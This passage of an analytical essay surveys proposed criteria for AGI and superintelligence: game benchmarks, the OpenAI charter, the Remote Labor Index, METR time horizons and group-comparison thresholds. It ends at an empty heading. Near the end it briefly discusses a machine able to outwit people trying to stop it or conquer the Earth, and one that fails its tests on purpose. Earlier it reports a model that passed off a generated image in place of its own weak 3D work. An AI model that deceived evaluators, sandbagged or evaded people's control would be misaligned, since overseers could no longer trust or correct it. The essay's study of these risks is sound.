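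The published comparisons gave models extra time to think, because AI GameStore and PlayerBench paused the game while the model decided. GPT-6.1 Sol took about ten seconds over each decision on PlayerBench, and a human player who waited that long in a running game would often have hit a wall. Models were limited to 100 decisions per task, which may have kept them from completing some of the longer tasks. Ying and colleagues found that models did about equally badly on games that need little speed, so slow reactions don't explain the low scores of 2025. But a model that plays well only when the game pauses for each decision would not match people at tennis games or anything else played in real time.

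Jiang and colleagues also had coding agents write programs that play the games without calling a model again. These programs react at full speed and cost 13 cents an hour to run, compared with about $55 an hour for GPT-6.1 Sol playing directly. They read the positions of objects as data instead of looking at the screen, so they don't compete with people on quite the same terms. If the rules allow tools, though, a system that writes a program to play an unfamiliar game well has arguably shown more general ability than one that plays the game directly.

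### Does skill at games carry over?

A criterion based on games is only interesting if success at games predicts other abilities. Deep Blue is the standard example of a case where it didn't. In the 1950s it was reasonable to think that a machine able to beat a chess champion could do much else, since people who play chess that well can, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

Requiring many unfamiliar games makes the inference much safer, because a developer can't build a specialist for each. Ying and colleagues ranked seven models on AI GameStore and found a correlation of 0.94 with their ranking on a general index of AI ability. Seven models is a very small sample, and rankings don't measure the level of ability. The same models that scored below 10% of the human median at casual games were far above the median adult on many academic exams. A model's rank at games may help predict its rank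 at chemistry, but how it compares with people at games does not show how it compares with them at chemistry.

Ying and colleagues also suggest that people design games as small versions of real activities and pass them on partly because they prepare players for life. If so, all human games together would exercise nearly every skill that people need. The argument has some merit, and games do demand a wider range of abilities than most exams cover. But the 100 games currently in AI GameStore cover a narrower range than human games as a whole. All of them last two minutes and use only a keyboard, none depends mainly on memory, and only one depends mainly on understanding other people.

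Longer games would fix part of this. Epoch AI tests models on *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game in which players must avoid tiring their characters too quickly. An expert loses about 0.6 cards to fatigue per round, and a player who moves at random loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1, often because they chased objectives recklessly.

Even a complete sample of games would be biased, because people keep the games they enjoy. Designers cut out waiting, paperwork and unclear instructions, and most games give quick feedback on whether a move was good. An accountant may spend a week finding out what a client wants and not learn until the following year whether the advice was right. A system could be excellent at every popular game without ever facing a task like that.

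## Doing the work that people are paid for

Under an economic criterion, AI counts as generally intelligent when it can do the work that people are paid to do. This work includes paperwork, waiting and unclear instructions, which game designers leave out. The best-known version of the criterion is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

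The idea is older than OpenAI. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), Nils Nilsson, one of the field's founders, argued that AI with human-level ability could do most of the tasks that people perform for pay. He suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in which machines have to do ordinary jobs. The sample jobs in his lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. He had in mind a general system that people could teach to do these jobs, as an employer trains new staff, rather than a separate program for each.

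### The charter, phrase by phrase

"Most economically valuable work" could refer to tasks, occupations, workers or wages, and the choice can change whether a system qualifies as AGI. Suppose a hypothetical town has 100 workers in five occupations, and two AI systems each outperform people at some of the tasks.

| Occupation | Workers | Yearly wage | Tasks in the job | Tasks system A does | Tasks system B does |
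|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionist | 20 | $30,000 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Bookkeeper | 10 | $50,000 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Translator | 10 | $50,000 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Teacher | 40 | $70,000 | 14 | 11 | 0 |
| Engineer | 20 | $100,000 | 14 | 11 | 0 |

System A can do 31 of the 40 tasks (78%), but not all the tasks in any one occupation. System B can do only 12 tasks (30%), but these include all the tasks in three of the five occupations. If "most" means more than half, A is an AGI when we count tasks and B is an AGI when we count occupations. B is not an AGI if we count workers or wages, because its three occupations employ only 40 of the 100 workers and pay only 25% of the wages.

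Counting complete jobs can miss the larger effect on employment, though it seems the stricter rule. If every task in a job takes equal time and people can divide the remaining tasks among themselves, the town would need about 23 workers alongside system A and 60 alongside system B.

The word "humans" could mean average adults or professionals. Most adults can't translate a contract or design a bridge, so a mediocre system could outperform the average adult at most skilled jobs. Outperforming the professionals who do those jobs is much harder. The charter also doesn't mention cost, so a system that writes slightly better reports at ten times the price might qualify.

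"Highly autonomous" presumably rules out tools that need constant supervision, but the charter doesn't specify how much help is allowed. *The OpenAI Mission*, a blog post by company co-founders Brockman and Sutskever, uses "automated systems" instead. A translation program that somebody has to start and check for every document is automated, but few people would call it highly autonomous.

The plural "systems" also matters, because a thousand specialised programs, each better than people at one job, could together outperform humans at most work even though none of them could learn a new job. AGI Society makes the related point that OpenAI's recent achievements involved abilities spread across two models, which doesn't show that either model has them all. An internal model produced the company's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and GPT-6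 Astra then formalised and checked it.

These gaps became important in September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) connected the announcement to the charter's definition. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) used a different standard, describing it as a possible moment when AI equals human capabilities. AGI Society points out that Brockman named no definition or test. An earlier statement by OpenAI's chief executive, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), keeps AGI as the company's mission but does not restate a definition or test either.

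Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic interests of the organisations trying to build it. They note that a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used a much better-defined standard, based on profit. Their suspicion is reasonable, but a self-serving definition can still be testable if somebody specifies the work and what the AI's performance will be compared with.

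### Real freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) does this for one kind of work. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the website Upwork. One project is to design new interiors for an apartment from a floor plan and photographs, and another is to make five short animations advertising a set of earbuds. The typical project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few long ones raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

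An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and produces what the client asked for. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's. They decide whether a reasonable client would accept it and whether it satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's version. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the majority answers yes.

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a total of nearly $144,000, or 1.2%, so scoring by value instead of by number of projects would have roughly halved its result. Many failures were elementary. Agents submitted files that wouldn't open, and one video lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

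| Date | Best published agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which reports about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model could do most of this work.

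Better harnesses account for some of the rise. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had an hour per project and little of the right software. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety) describes the set-up used by July, which gave agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. But Claude Opus 4.8 used the same set-up and scored only 8.3%, about half as much as Fable 5, so the models must also have improved a great deal. Fable 5 did have a larger budget, at $150 per project compared with $50, though even $150 is less than the median freelancer charged.

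The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent. The agent gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human judges had given it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator and didn't show its own crude 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software, which AI judges do badly. If a company could meet an economic criterion by satisfying an automated judge, false passes of this kind would be likely.

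It is hard to choose a pass mark that represents human parity. Every project comes with a successful human result, so the freelancers score 100% by construction. A second freelancer of equal skill would sometimes do worse than the first, and so would score below 100%. If the judges always preferred one version to the other, the second freelancer would score about 50%. The true figure is probably well above that, because the judges also accept equally good work. To find it, the researchers would have to pay other freelancers to do the same projects.

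### What the sample omits

The 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 work categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to clients, working in a team or using one's hands. They also excluded long-term roles with no fixed end and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Judges had to be able to view the finished work in a web browser, and Brand and Burnham note that this tilts the sample towards video, design and other multimedia projects.

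Some of these exclusions probably make AI look better than it is. The researchers checked that every brief contained all the information needed, whereas a real designer may spend days finding out what a client wants. Others make AI look worse. The researchers dropped most kinds of writing because models could already do many of those projects. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a system scoring 100% might still do worse than people at the excluded work. Likewise, Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% does not mean that it can do 41.3% of all remote work.

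Results also depend heavily on which tasks a test includes. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. They are mostly research and writing, and take professionals about seven hours on average. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham found that the best model on GDPval matched or beat the professionals 74% of the time, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%. If AGI means AI that can do "most economically valuable work", someone could have used GDPval to claim that month that it had arrived, even though the best AI was still failing nearly all of the Remote Labor Index.

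Brand and Burnham think that even near-perfect scores on both tests would not mean AI could replace whole professions. Workers would spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. A system that needs a person to plan and check its work may not count as "highly autonomous" under the charter's wording.

The length of a project is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Success rates on the Remote Labor Index didn't fall as the human working time rose, so METR's time horizons, which rate models by the length of task they can complete, don't fit this work well. A model may finish in minutes an illustration that would take a person hours, yet be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person could transcribe quickly.

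### A job chosen by the judge

Andrew Ng's proposed Turing-AGI test restores several of the missing parts. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* describes a test in which an AI system or a skilled professional works on a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as Zoom. A judge designs several days of work for the test subject, who might, for example, train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback throughout. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

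Developers can't train for a particular set of questions, because the judge doesn't reveal the work in advance. The subject also has to deal with other people and learn on the job. Ng hopes the test will deflate claims that AGI is a few quarters away, and he would welcome a contest that every system failed. He thinks such claims mislead students choosing careers and executives choosing investments.

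The proposal needs a rule about how many jobs to test. If the test used one job picked at random, a system that could do only a third of all remote jobs would have a one in three chance of passing. With six jobs, its chance of passing all of them would be about 1 in 700. The proposal also needs to specify how much experience the professional has. Someone who has worked in call centres for ten years has had far more practice than the judge's few days of training can provide, although a model may have read thousands of call transcripts.

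### Does making coffee count?

Ng's test excludes physical work by design. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak thought machines would fail at such work, and predicted in a 2007 interview that no robot would ever be able to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Others turned his prediction into a "coffee test" for AGI, as MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) recounts. To pass, a robot has to find the kitchen, the coffee machine, the coffee and a mug, then work out how to use a machine it may never have seen.

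This test would be a poor complete criterion because a robot that is good at kitchens and useless elsewhere could pass it, while a brilliant system without a body could fail. It is more useful for drawing attention to the physical work that other criteria implicitly include. Nilsson's sample jobs include cleaning and roofing, and the charter isn't limited to office work.

If 60% of a country's wages paid for jobs that require physical work, software without a robot could do at most 40% of the work measured by wages. It would fail the charter's test even if it outperformed every lawyer, programmer and accountant. The same software would easily pass a test limited to work done at a computer. Both tests are defensible, and the second is closer to the usual meaning of AGI, which concerns cognitive tasks. But a company that uses the second test shouldn't say its system can do most jobs.

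### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The wording of a survey question can strongly affect AI researchers' forecasts. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked some researchers in late 2023 when machines working without help would do every task better and more cheaply than people. They asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do the whole job better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

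These dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation too. Respondents were also told to consider what was feasible rather than what employers would adopt, and to ignore jobs such as juror, where being human is itself an advantage.

The questions asked before the forecast may explain part of the gap. Researchers who were asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon may make automation seem further away than reading the abstract phrase "every task" does. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an earlier survey with the same two wordings, found a similar gap, with forecasts of 45 years for tasks and 122 years for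 occupations.

The expected date also depends on what share of tasks AI must be able to do. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of people at three AI conferences in 2018, which asked what share of paid human tasks machines could do. The median forecasts were 40% after five years and 60% after ten. Respondents put an even chance on 90% after 25 years and on 99% after 50. They therefore expected AI to meet the charter's standard before 2028 if "most" means more than half of tasks, but not until 2068 if it means 99%.

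All these forecasts predate the systems of 2026, so they are poor evidence about when AI will reach either standard. The gaps between the forecasts still matter because they come from how people answer the questions.

### More than any one person can do

No one can do most jobs. The Remote Labor Index includes architecture, music production and 3D animation, so a typical adult would probably score close to zero. Even an excellent architect would fail most of the animation projects. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that they compare AI with the combined skills of many specialists, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues compare it with one well-educated person.

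The economic criterion can therefore exclude a system with roughly human ability. A machine that could learn any job as quickly as a talented school-leaver would fail the criterion if it had not yet learned one, even though people would credit the school-leaver with general intelligence.

Nilsson's emphasis on teaching suggests a way to fix this problem. Evaluators could pick occupations at random, give the system the training a new employee would get, and require it to become competent in as many as a typical adult could. That number would again depend on whether they counted workers or occupations. A typical adult could probably learn within weeks the jobs that a large share of workers do, since so many people are cashiers, cleaners and assistants. The same adult could learn a much smaller share of distinct occupations, because the list counts surgeons and judges the same as cashiers.

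Without this repair, the criterion describes something between AGI and superintelligence. A system that slightly outperforms the average translator, bookkeeper and engineer has more breadth than any person has ever had. But it may be well below the best people in each field, and superintelligence has to far exceed them.

### Ability, adoption and new jobs

Employers may take years to use a system that could already do a job. If AI became able to do most work in 2028 but didn't take over most work until 2040, the charter's definition could be read as met in either year. Adoption is easier to observe than ability, because governments publish employment figures. But those figures also depend on prices, habits and law. If a country required every pharmacy to have a human pharmacist, pharmacists would stay employed there even if machines could do their job.

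Ability is closer to what people mean by intelligence, but judging it one task at a time can be misleading. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, observes that new technology often changes a whole process instead of doing each task that people did. Online booking removed much of a travel agent's work without any program that could discuss destinations with a customer. An AI system might likewise make an occupation unnecessary even if it failed a test of that occupation's tasks.

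The work people are paid for also changes as machines take over parts of it. Suppose people are paid for 100 kinds of task and AI takes over 60. Some years later, people have moved to 60 new kinds of task that AI can't yet do. If judges count only the tasks people are paid for at that point, the AI's share is zero, although it still does the original 60. An AI can therefore keep failing a criterion based on current human jobs even as it takes over more work.

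Fixing the list of jobs at a particular date stops this but creates the opposite problem. In 1800, most people in most countries worked in farming. Tractors and harvesters would do a large share of the work on a list from that year, but nobody thinks they are generally intelligent.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that AI differs from earlier machines in this respect. The electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living, but it couldn't do the jobs they moved to. An AI system that could do all current remote work, without having been tuned to the test, would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs as they appeared. This seems plausible, and judges could check it by supplementing a fixed list of occupations with ones that emerged after the system's training. A system that learned the new jobs about as fast as people did would have shown an ability that earlier machines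 lacked.

### Did a model already qualify?

All these ambiguities came up in a dispute at the start of 2026. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, said Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed. She pointed to useful cognitive work the model couldn't do, such as running a vending machine at a profit. She also thought AI agents were still worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, so they did badly on long, open-ended projects even where they beat experts at single tasks.

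The vending machine is a good counterexample under the definition Cotra also quotes, which requires "virtually all" cognitive tasks. It doesn't refute a claim about "most" valuable work, because a system could fail at vending machines and hundreds of other jobs and still do more than half. Her point about long projects is much stronger, because they make up a large part of paid work. Opus 4.5's score of only about 4% on the Remote Labor Index also supports her. Ball's side could have cited the high scores on GDPval. Neither result was decisive without an agreed list of work, though the charter's requirement of high autonomy favoured Cotra.

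Cotra did not think this argument was worth much effort, because "AGI" is easy to water down. She proposed a different milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems and their machines that could keep running and making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, make chips and build the robots that do all this. She thought AI might reach this milestone within five years and was more likely than not to reach it within ten.

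This definition avoids having to decide which jobs count, because the systems must do whatever work their survival requires, including physical work. They must actually be doing that work, so AI that could run a chip factory wouldn't qualify if people still ran all the factories. Cotra regards this requirement as an advantage, since she expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of being able to.

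Nobody can test the condition directly, so judges would have to estimate how much the remaining human workers mattered. Cotra expects a period when robots and AI do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the people are still needed. The standard is also far above roughly human ability, since no person could keep a chip industry running alone. No single company could either, because each company depends on suppliers all over the world.

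## Outperforming large groups of people over long periods

No single person could run a chip industry, and large organisations take years to develop airliners and vaccines. This suggests that superintelligence could be defined by comparing a system with a group of people who are given more time, rather than with one person. The definition would then not have to specify how much better than the best individual the system must be.

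### Where percentiles run out

The best-known scale of AI ability still compares systems with individuals. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind rated systems separately on breadth and performance. A narrow system does a clearly defined set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They measured performance by percentiles of skilled adults, meaning those who have the relevant skill at all. A test of written English, for example, would compare the system only with people who are literate and fluent in English.

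| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
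| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

To qualify for a level, a general system has to reach that level's percentile on "most" tasks. Suppose a system reaches the 50th percentile on 90 out of 100 tasks and the 90th percentile on 60. It is an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but only a Competent AGI if "most" means 80%.

Genewein and colleagues use the Competent level as their definition of AGI. They add that a system that reached only expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. Simple arithmetic supports this, since only one person in ten billion would be in the top tenth in all of ten fields if people's rankings in them were unrelated. Rankings are somewhat correlated, but hardly anyone is qualified in even three fields as different as translation, surgery and structural engineering.

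A percentile scale can't distinguish between systems that outperform everyone. A chess program rated 2,900 would be slightly better than any person has ever been. Under the standard rating formula, a program rated 3,600 would score about 98% against it, but both would get the same level because both outperform 100% of people. Percentiles also don't measure how a system compares with people working together. A system slightly better than the best engineer at every task, but no faster, might need centuries to design an airliner that a company of thousands can design in a few years.

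### From one expert's hour to everybody's year

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a scale that extends beyond comparisons with individual people. He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task.

| Time t | Some of Ngo's examples |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognising an object in a picture |
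| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short passage |
| 1 hour | Sitting an exam, diagnosing a patient |
| 1 day | Negotiating a business deal, reviewing a scientific paper |
| 1 month | Founding a start-up, becoming proficient in a new field |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

Ngo compares systems with experts because most people have so little practice at chess or programming that beating them is weak evidence of a system's ability. The time limit applies only to the people. He suggests that a more careful definition might account for the fraction of the world's computing power the machine uses, but he expects this will rarely matter.

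For superhuman systems, Ngo adds a second number, the size of the group the system is compared with. A (t,n)-AGI outperforms any group of n people working together on a task for time t. He typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outperform everyone alive working together for a year.

He stops at a year because people can almost always split longer projects, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole. A commenter objected that learning higher mathematics from scratch or becoming a surgeon takes longer than a year. The objection seems right, and a larger group doesn't help, since students can't divide one surgeon's training among themselves.

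Another commenter pointed out that the physicist Edward Witten can answer some questions about string theory in a second because he has studied it for decades. Ngo replied that questions chosen to suit one expert's past work are an unfair sample, and that a month of research on a new device should count as a month-long task. This works if the tester times the learning and the answering together, since otherwise a "one-second" task can depend on years of practice that the tester didn't count.

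Adding people also raises the standard less reliably than adding time. A thousand people can answer a thousand trivia questions in an hour, but they can't write a good novel in that time. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat more than 50,000 people in a game of chess over the internet. They voted on their moves, with advice from young experts, but would have done better to let their strongest player choose the moves. A criterion that compares an AI with a group therefore has to specify how well the group organises itself.

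### What METR's time horizons measure

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the nearest thing to a measured value of t, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They paid experts to do software tasks and recorded how long each task took. They ran AI agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone, and agents that succeed are usually several times faster than people.

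They put the horizon of OpenAI's o3, a leading model of 2025, at around 110 minutes, and found that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

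A model's horizon depends heavily on the required reliability. tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's horizon in 2025 was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. The success curve is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the logarithm of human time, so these two points determine the rest of it.

| Required success rate | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
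| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 95% | About 4 minutes (calculated) |
| 99% | About 30 seconds (calculated) |

The last two rows are rough. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation publishes no 99% figure because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

For newer models the gap may be wider. The figures Huxiu reported for GPT-6 Astra, 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%, probably belong to Opus 4.6, because the first matches Cotra's figure for that older model. If Astra's curve is shaped like Opus 4.6's or GPT-5's, its horizon of about 40 hours at 50% would shrink to between four and seven hours at 80%. Astra would then pass a test of eight-hour software tasks that required 50% reliability but fail one that required 80%.

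A model with a 50% success rate may solve some tasks every time and others never. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would therefore help with only some of the tasks. Similarly, Cotra reports that of 19 tasks that would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least sometimes but only four reliably.

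### How far the horizons can be trusted

Measurements of the longest tasks are already uncertain. Opus 4.6's time horizon was estimated at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that its task set included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but that testers had timed people on only five of them, so the other times were estimates. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) recalculated the results with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

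Multiplying the time a task takes people by a fixed factor doesn't raise its difficulty for AI by a fixed amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

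A larger problem with using these results to measure t is that METR's main tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, while a t-AGI has to do most cognitive tasks. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. A system with horizons of 40 hours, 10 hours, 2 hours, 20 minutes and 1 minute in five equally important fields can do two-hour tasks in three of them, so it is roughly a two-hour AGI, even though its longest horizon is 20 times that.

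METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. These multiples are uncertain because Naam converts scores from one index into METR's units, but they are consistent with METR's finding that agents do worse on messier work.

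If the 3.6-month doubling continued, the software horizon would go from a working week to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months, or by the middle of 2028. This would be a milestone for one expert's work, but the trend can't show when a system will outperform a group. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Large groups have their greatest advantage on this kind of work, so the time horizon measures t with n fixed at one.

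### Tens of thousands of experts with the technology of 2010

Genewein and colleagues set the most specific threshold for superintelligence. The system should at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and culture of 2010. A group of this size resembles a specialised research field or a large corporation. The system should also need much less time than the experts, "say by a factor of 10 or more".

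A group of 20,000 experts working for ten years would contribute 200,000 person-years. Ngo's (1 year, 8 billion) standard involves 40,000 times as much human labour, but that ratio overstates how much harder his standard is to meet. Few problems have useful work for eight billion people, and some discoveries need ten years of experiments in which each depends on the one before. Genewein and colleagues avoid the problem with Kasparov's crowd by comparing the system with the best the group could achieve, whether through its best member or a team of the ideal size. The system can also be a collective, perhaps of millions of copies.

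The test fixes the date of the technology people can use because human ability keeps rising. People with better textbooks, instruments and computers can do more, so a system that outperformed every research field one year might fail the same test later without having changed. With no fixed date, people could even match a superintelligence at any task by building one themselves and having it do the task. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years and the technology of 2010 would not be enough to build one. There is some historical support for this, since AI researchers had steadily improving hardware in the ten years from 2010 and did not come close to building a superintelligence.

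Fixing the date creates a different unfairness, because a current model might win by using science published after that date. For example, scientists developed the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 in 2012. If the task is to design a gene therapy, the experts of 2010 first have to invent a similar tool, while the model has read thousands of papers about how to use one. To remove this advantage, testers could train a system only on material from before 2010, or choose problems on which later discoveries don't help.

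The speed requirement can also exclude systems for reasons unrelated to intelligence. If two years of a ten-year drug project are spent waiting to see whether patients stay healthy, a system that did everything else instantly would be only five times faster, and would fail a test that required it to be ten times faster. A judge could count only the time spent on thinking and planning, or drop the speed requirement for tasks with unavoidable waits.

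### When adding people stops helping

Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is superintelligent once it performs virtually as well alone as it does working with a large group of people. In chess, for example, a strong player using a program could improve on the program's own play for some years after Deep Blue. Programs are now so good that a person who overrules one usually makes its play worse.

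They rejected the definition for two reasons. First, it sets a higher standard, possibly much higher if people with AI tools can keep contributing long after AI has surpassed them. Second, it could wrongly suggest that people would no longer be needed. Even if people could add no useful thinking, someone would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile.

The second reason concerns how readers might misunderstand the definition, but it also raises a practical problem. A group designing a park for itself knows what it wants, so its members would improve almost any design. Testers could fix this by letting the system interview the members first.

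An advantage of this definition is that testers don't have to recreate the conditions of 2010. They can have the system work on some problems alone and on others with a team, then compare the results. But the problems must be suitably difficult. If they are so hard that neither the system nor the team can make any progress, adding people changes nothing, and even a very weak system appears to pass. A weak system also appears to pass if the problem is as easy as noughts and crosses, because it already plays perfectly without the team.

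Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly suggested a similar definition in 2025, under which AI becomes superintelligent when it can run a major company, a country or a large laboratory better by itself than any person can with AI's help. But if the assisted person has access to the same AI, they can match its results by copying all its decisions. The AI alone can do better only if people change its decisions for the worse, so the criterion partly measures people's tendency to override the AI when they shouldn't. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring only that people add nothing.

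Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define a related milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, as roughly the point where a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They all forecast that this will probably happen in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. A company could reach this point while its human researchers were still improving the AI's work, so the milestone may come well before human obsolescence.

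### A comparison nobody can run

Testers can't carry out the main comparison in either Ngo's definition or that of Genewein and colleagues. Genewein and colleagues' definition covers virtually all fields, and hiring 20,000 experts for ten years at $100,000 each per year would cost $20 billion for a single problem. The experts would also have to forget everything they had learned since 2010. Ngo's comparison would require everyone on Earth to stop their other activities for a year.

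Testers could more easily afford to compare a system with smaller groups. They could give the same week-long problem to one expert, to teams of 10 and to teams of 100, and measure how much the results improve with team size. At $2,000 per expert per week, a team of 100 would cost $200,000. If a system beat the teams of 100 by a wide margin and results had stopped improving as teams grew, it would probably beat 20,000 people at that problem too. If results were still improving quickly, testers could infer little about larger groups.

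Another substitute is to compare a system with the past work of a research field, since a field is a group of about the right size that has already worked for decades. By 2010, after almost 40 years of collecting, the public archive of experimentally determined protein structures had about 70,000 entries. By 2022, DeepMind's AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million structures. Predictions are less certain than experiments, and the comparison isn't independent because AlphaFold learned from the archive. Still, it shows that a program can outdo a whole field at one task. Genewein and colleagues don't count AlphaFold as superintelligence because it is superhuman in only one domain.

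### Everything except cooking

A system could also have vast effects without being superior in every field. The online essay *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* imagines a machine that far surpasses people at everything except fine cuisine, and could still cure cancer or conquer the Earth. The essay concludes that surpassing people in all areas is sufficient for such power but not necessary.

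The example is a counterexample to Good's definition, which covers all intellectual activities, but not to a definition that requires only "virtually all" of them, since that allows one gap in cooking. A larger gap would still be a problem for the second definition. A machine that was superhuman at biology, programming and persuasion but mediocre in half of all other fields would not qualify, yet it might still transform the world. This would be a serious false negative for a government that wanted warning of dangerous systems.

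The essay's own criterion is whether an AI is able and motivated to outwit people who are trying to stop it. An airport train that takes a passenger to the wrong terminal defeats the passenger's wishes without outwitting them. This criterion is closer to what worries people, but because it requires motivation, it excludes an equally able system that always obeys. It is also unusually hard to test, because a machine that could outwit its testers could deliberately fail. A failed test would therefore be least informative about the most dangerous machines.

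### Work that people can't judge

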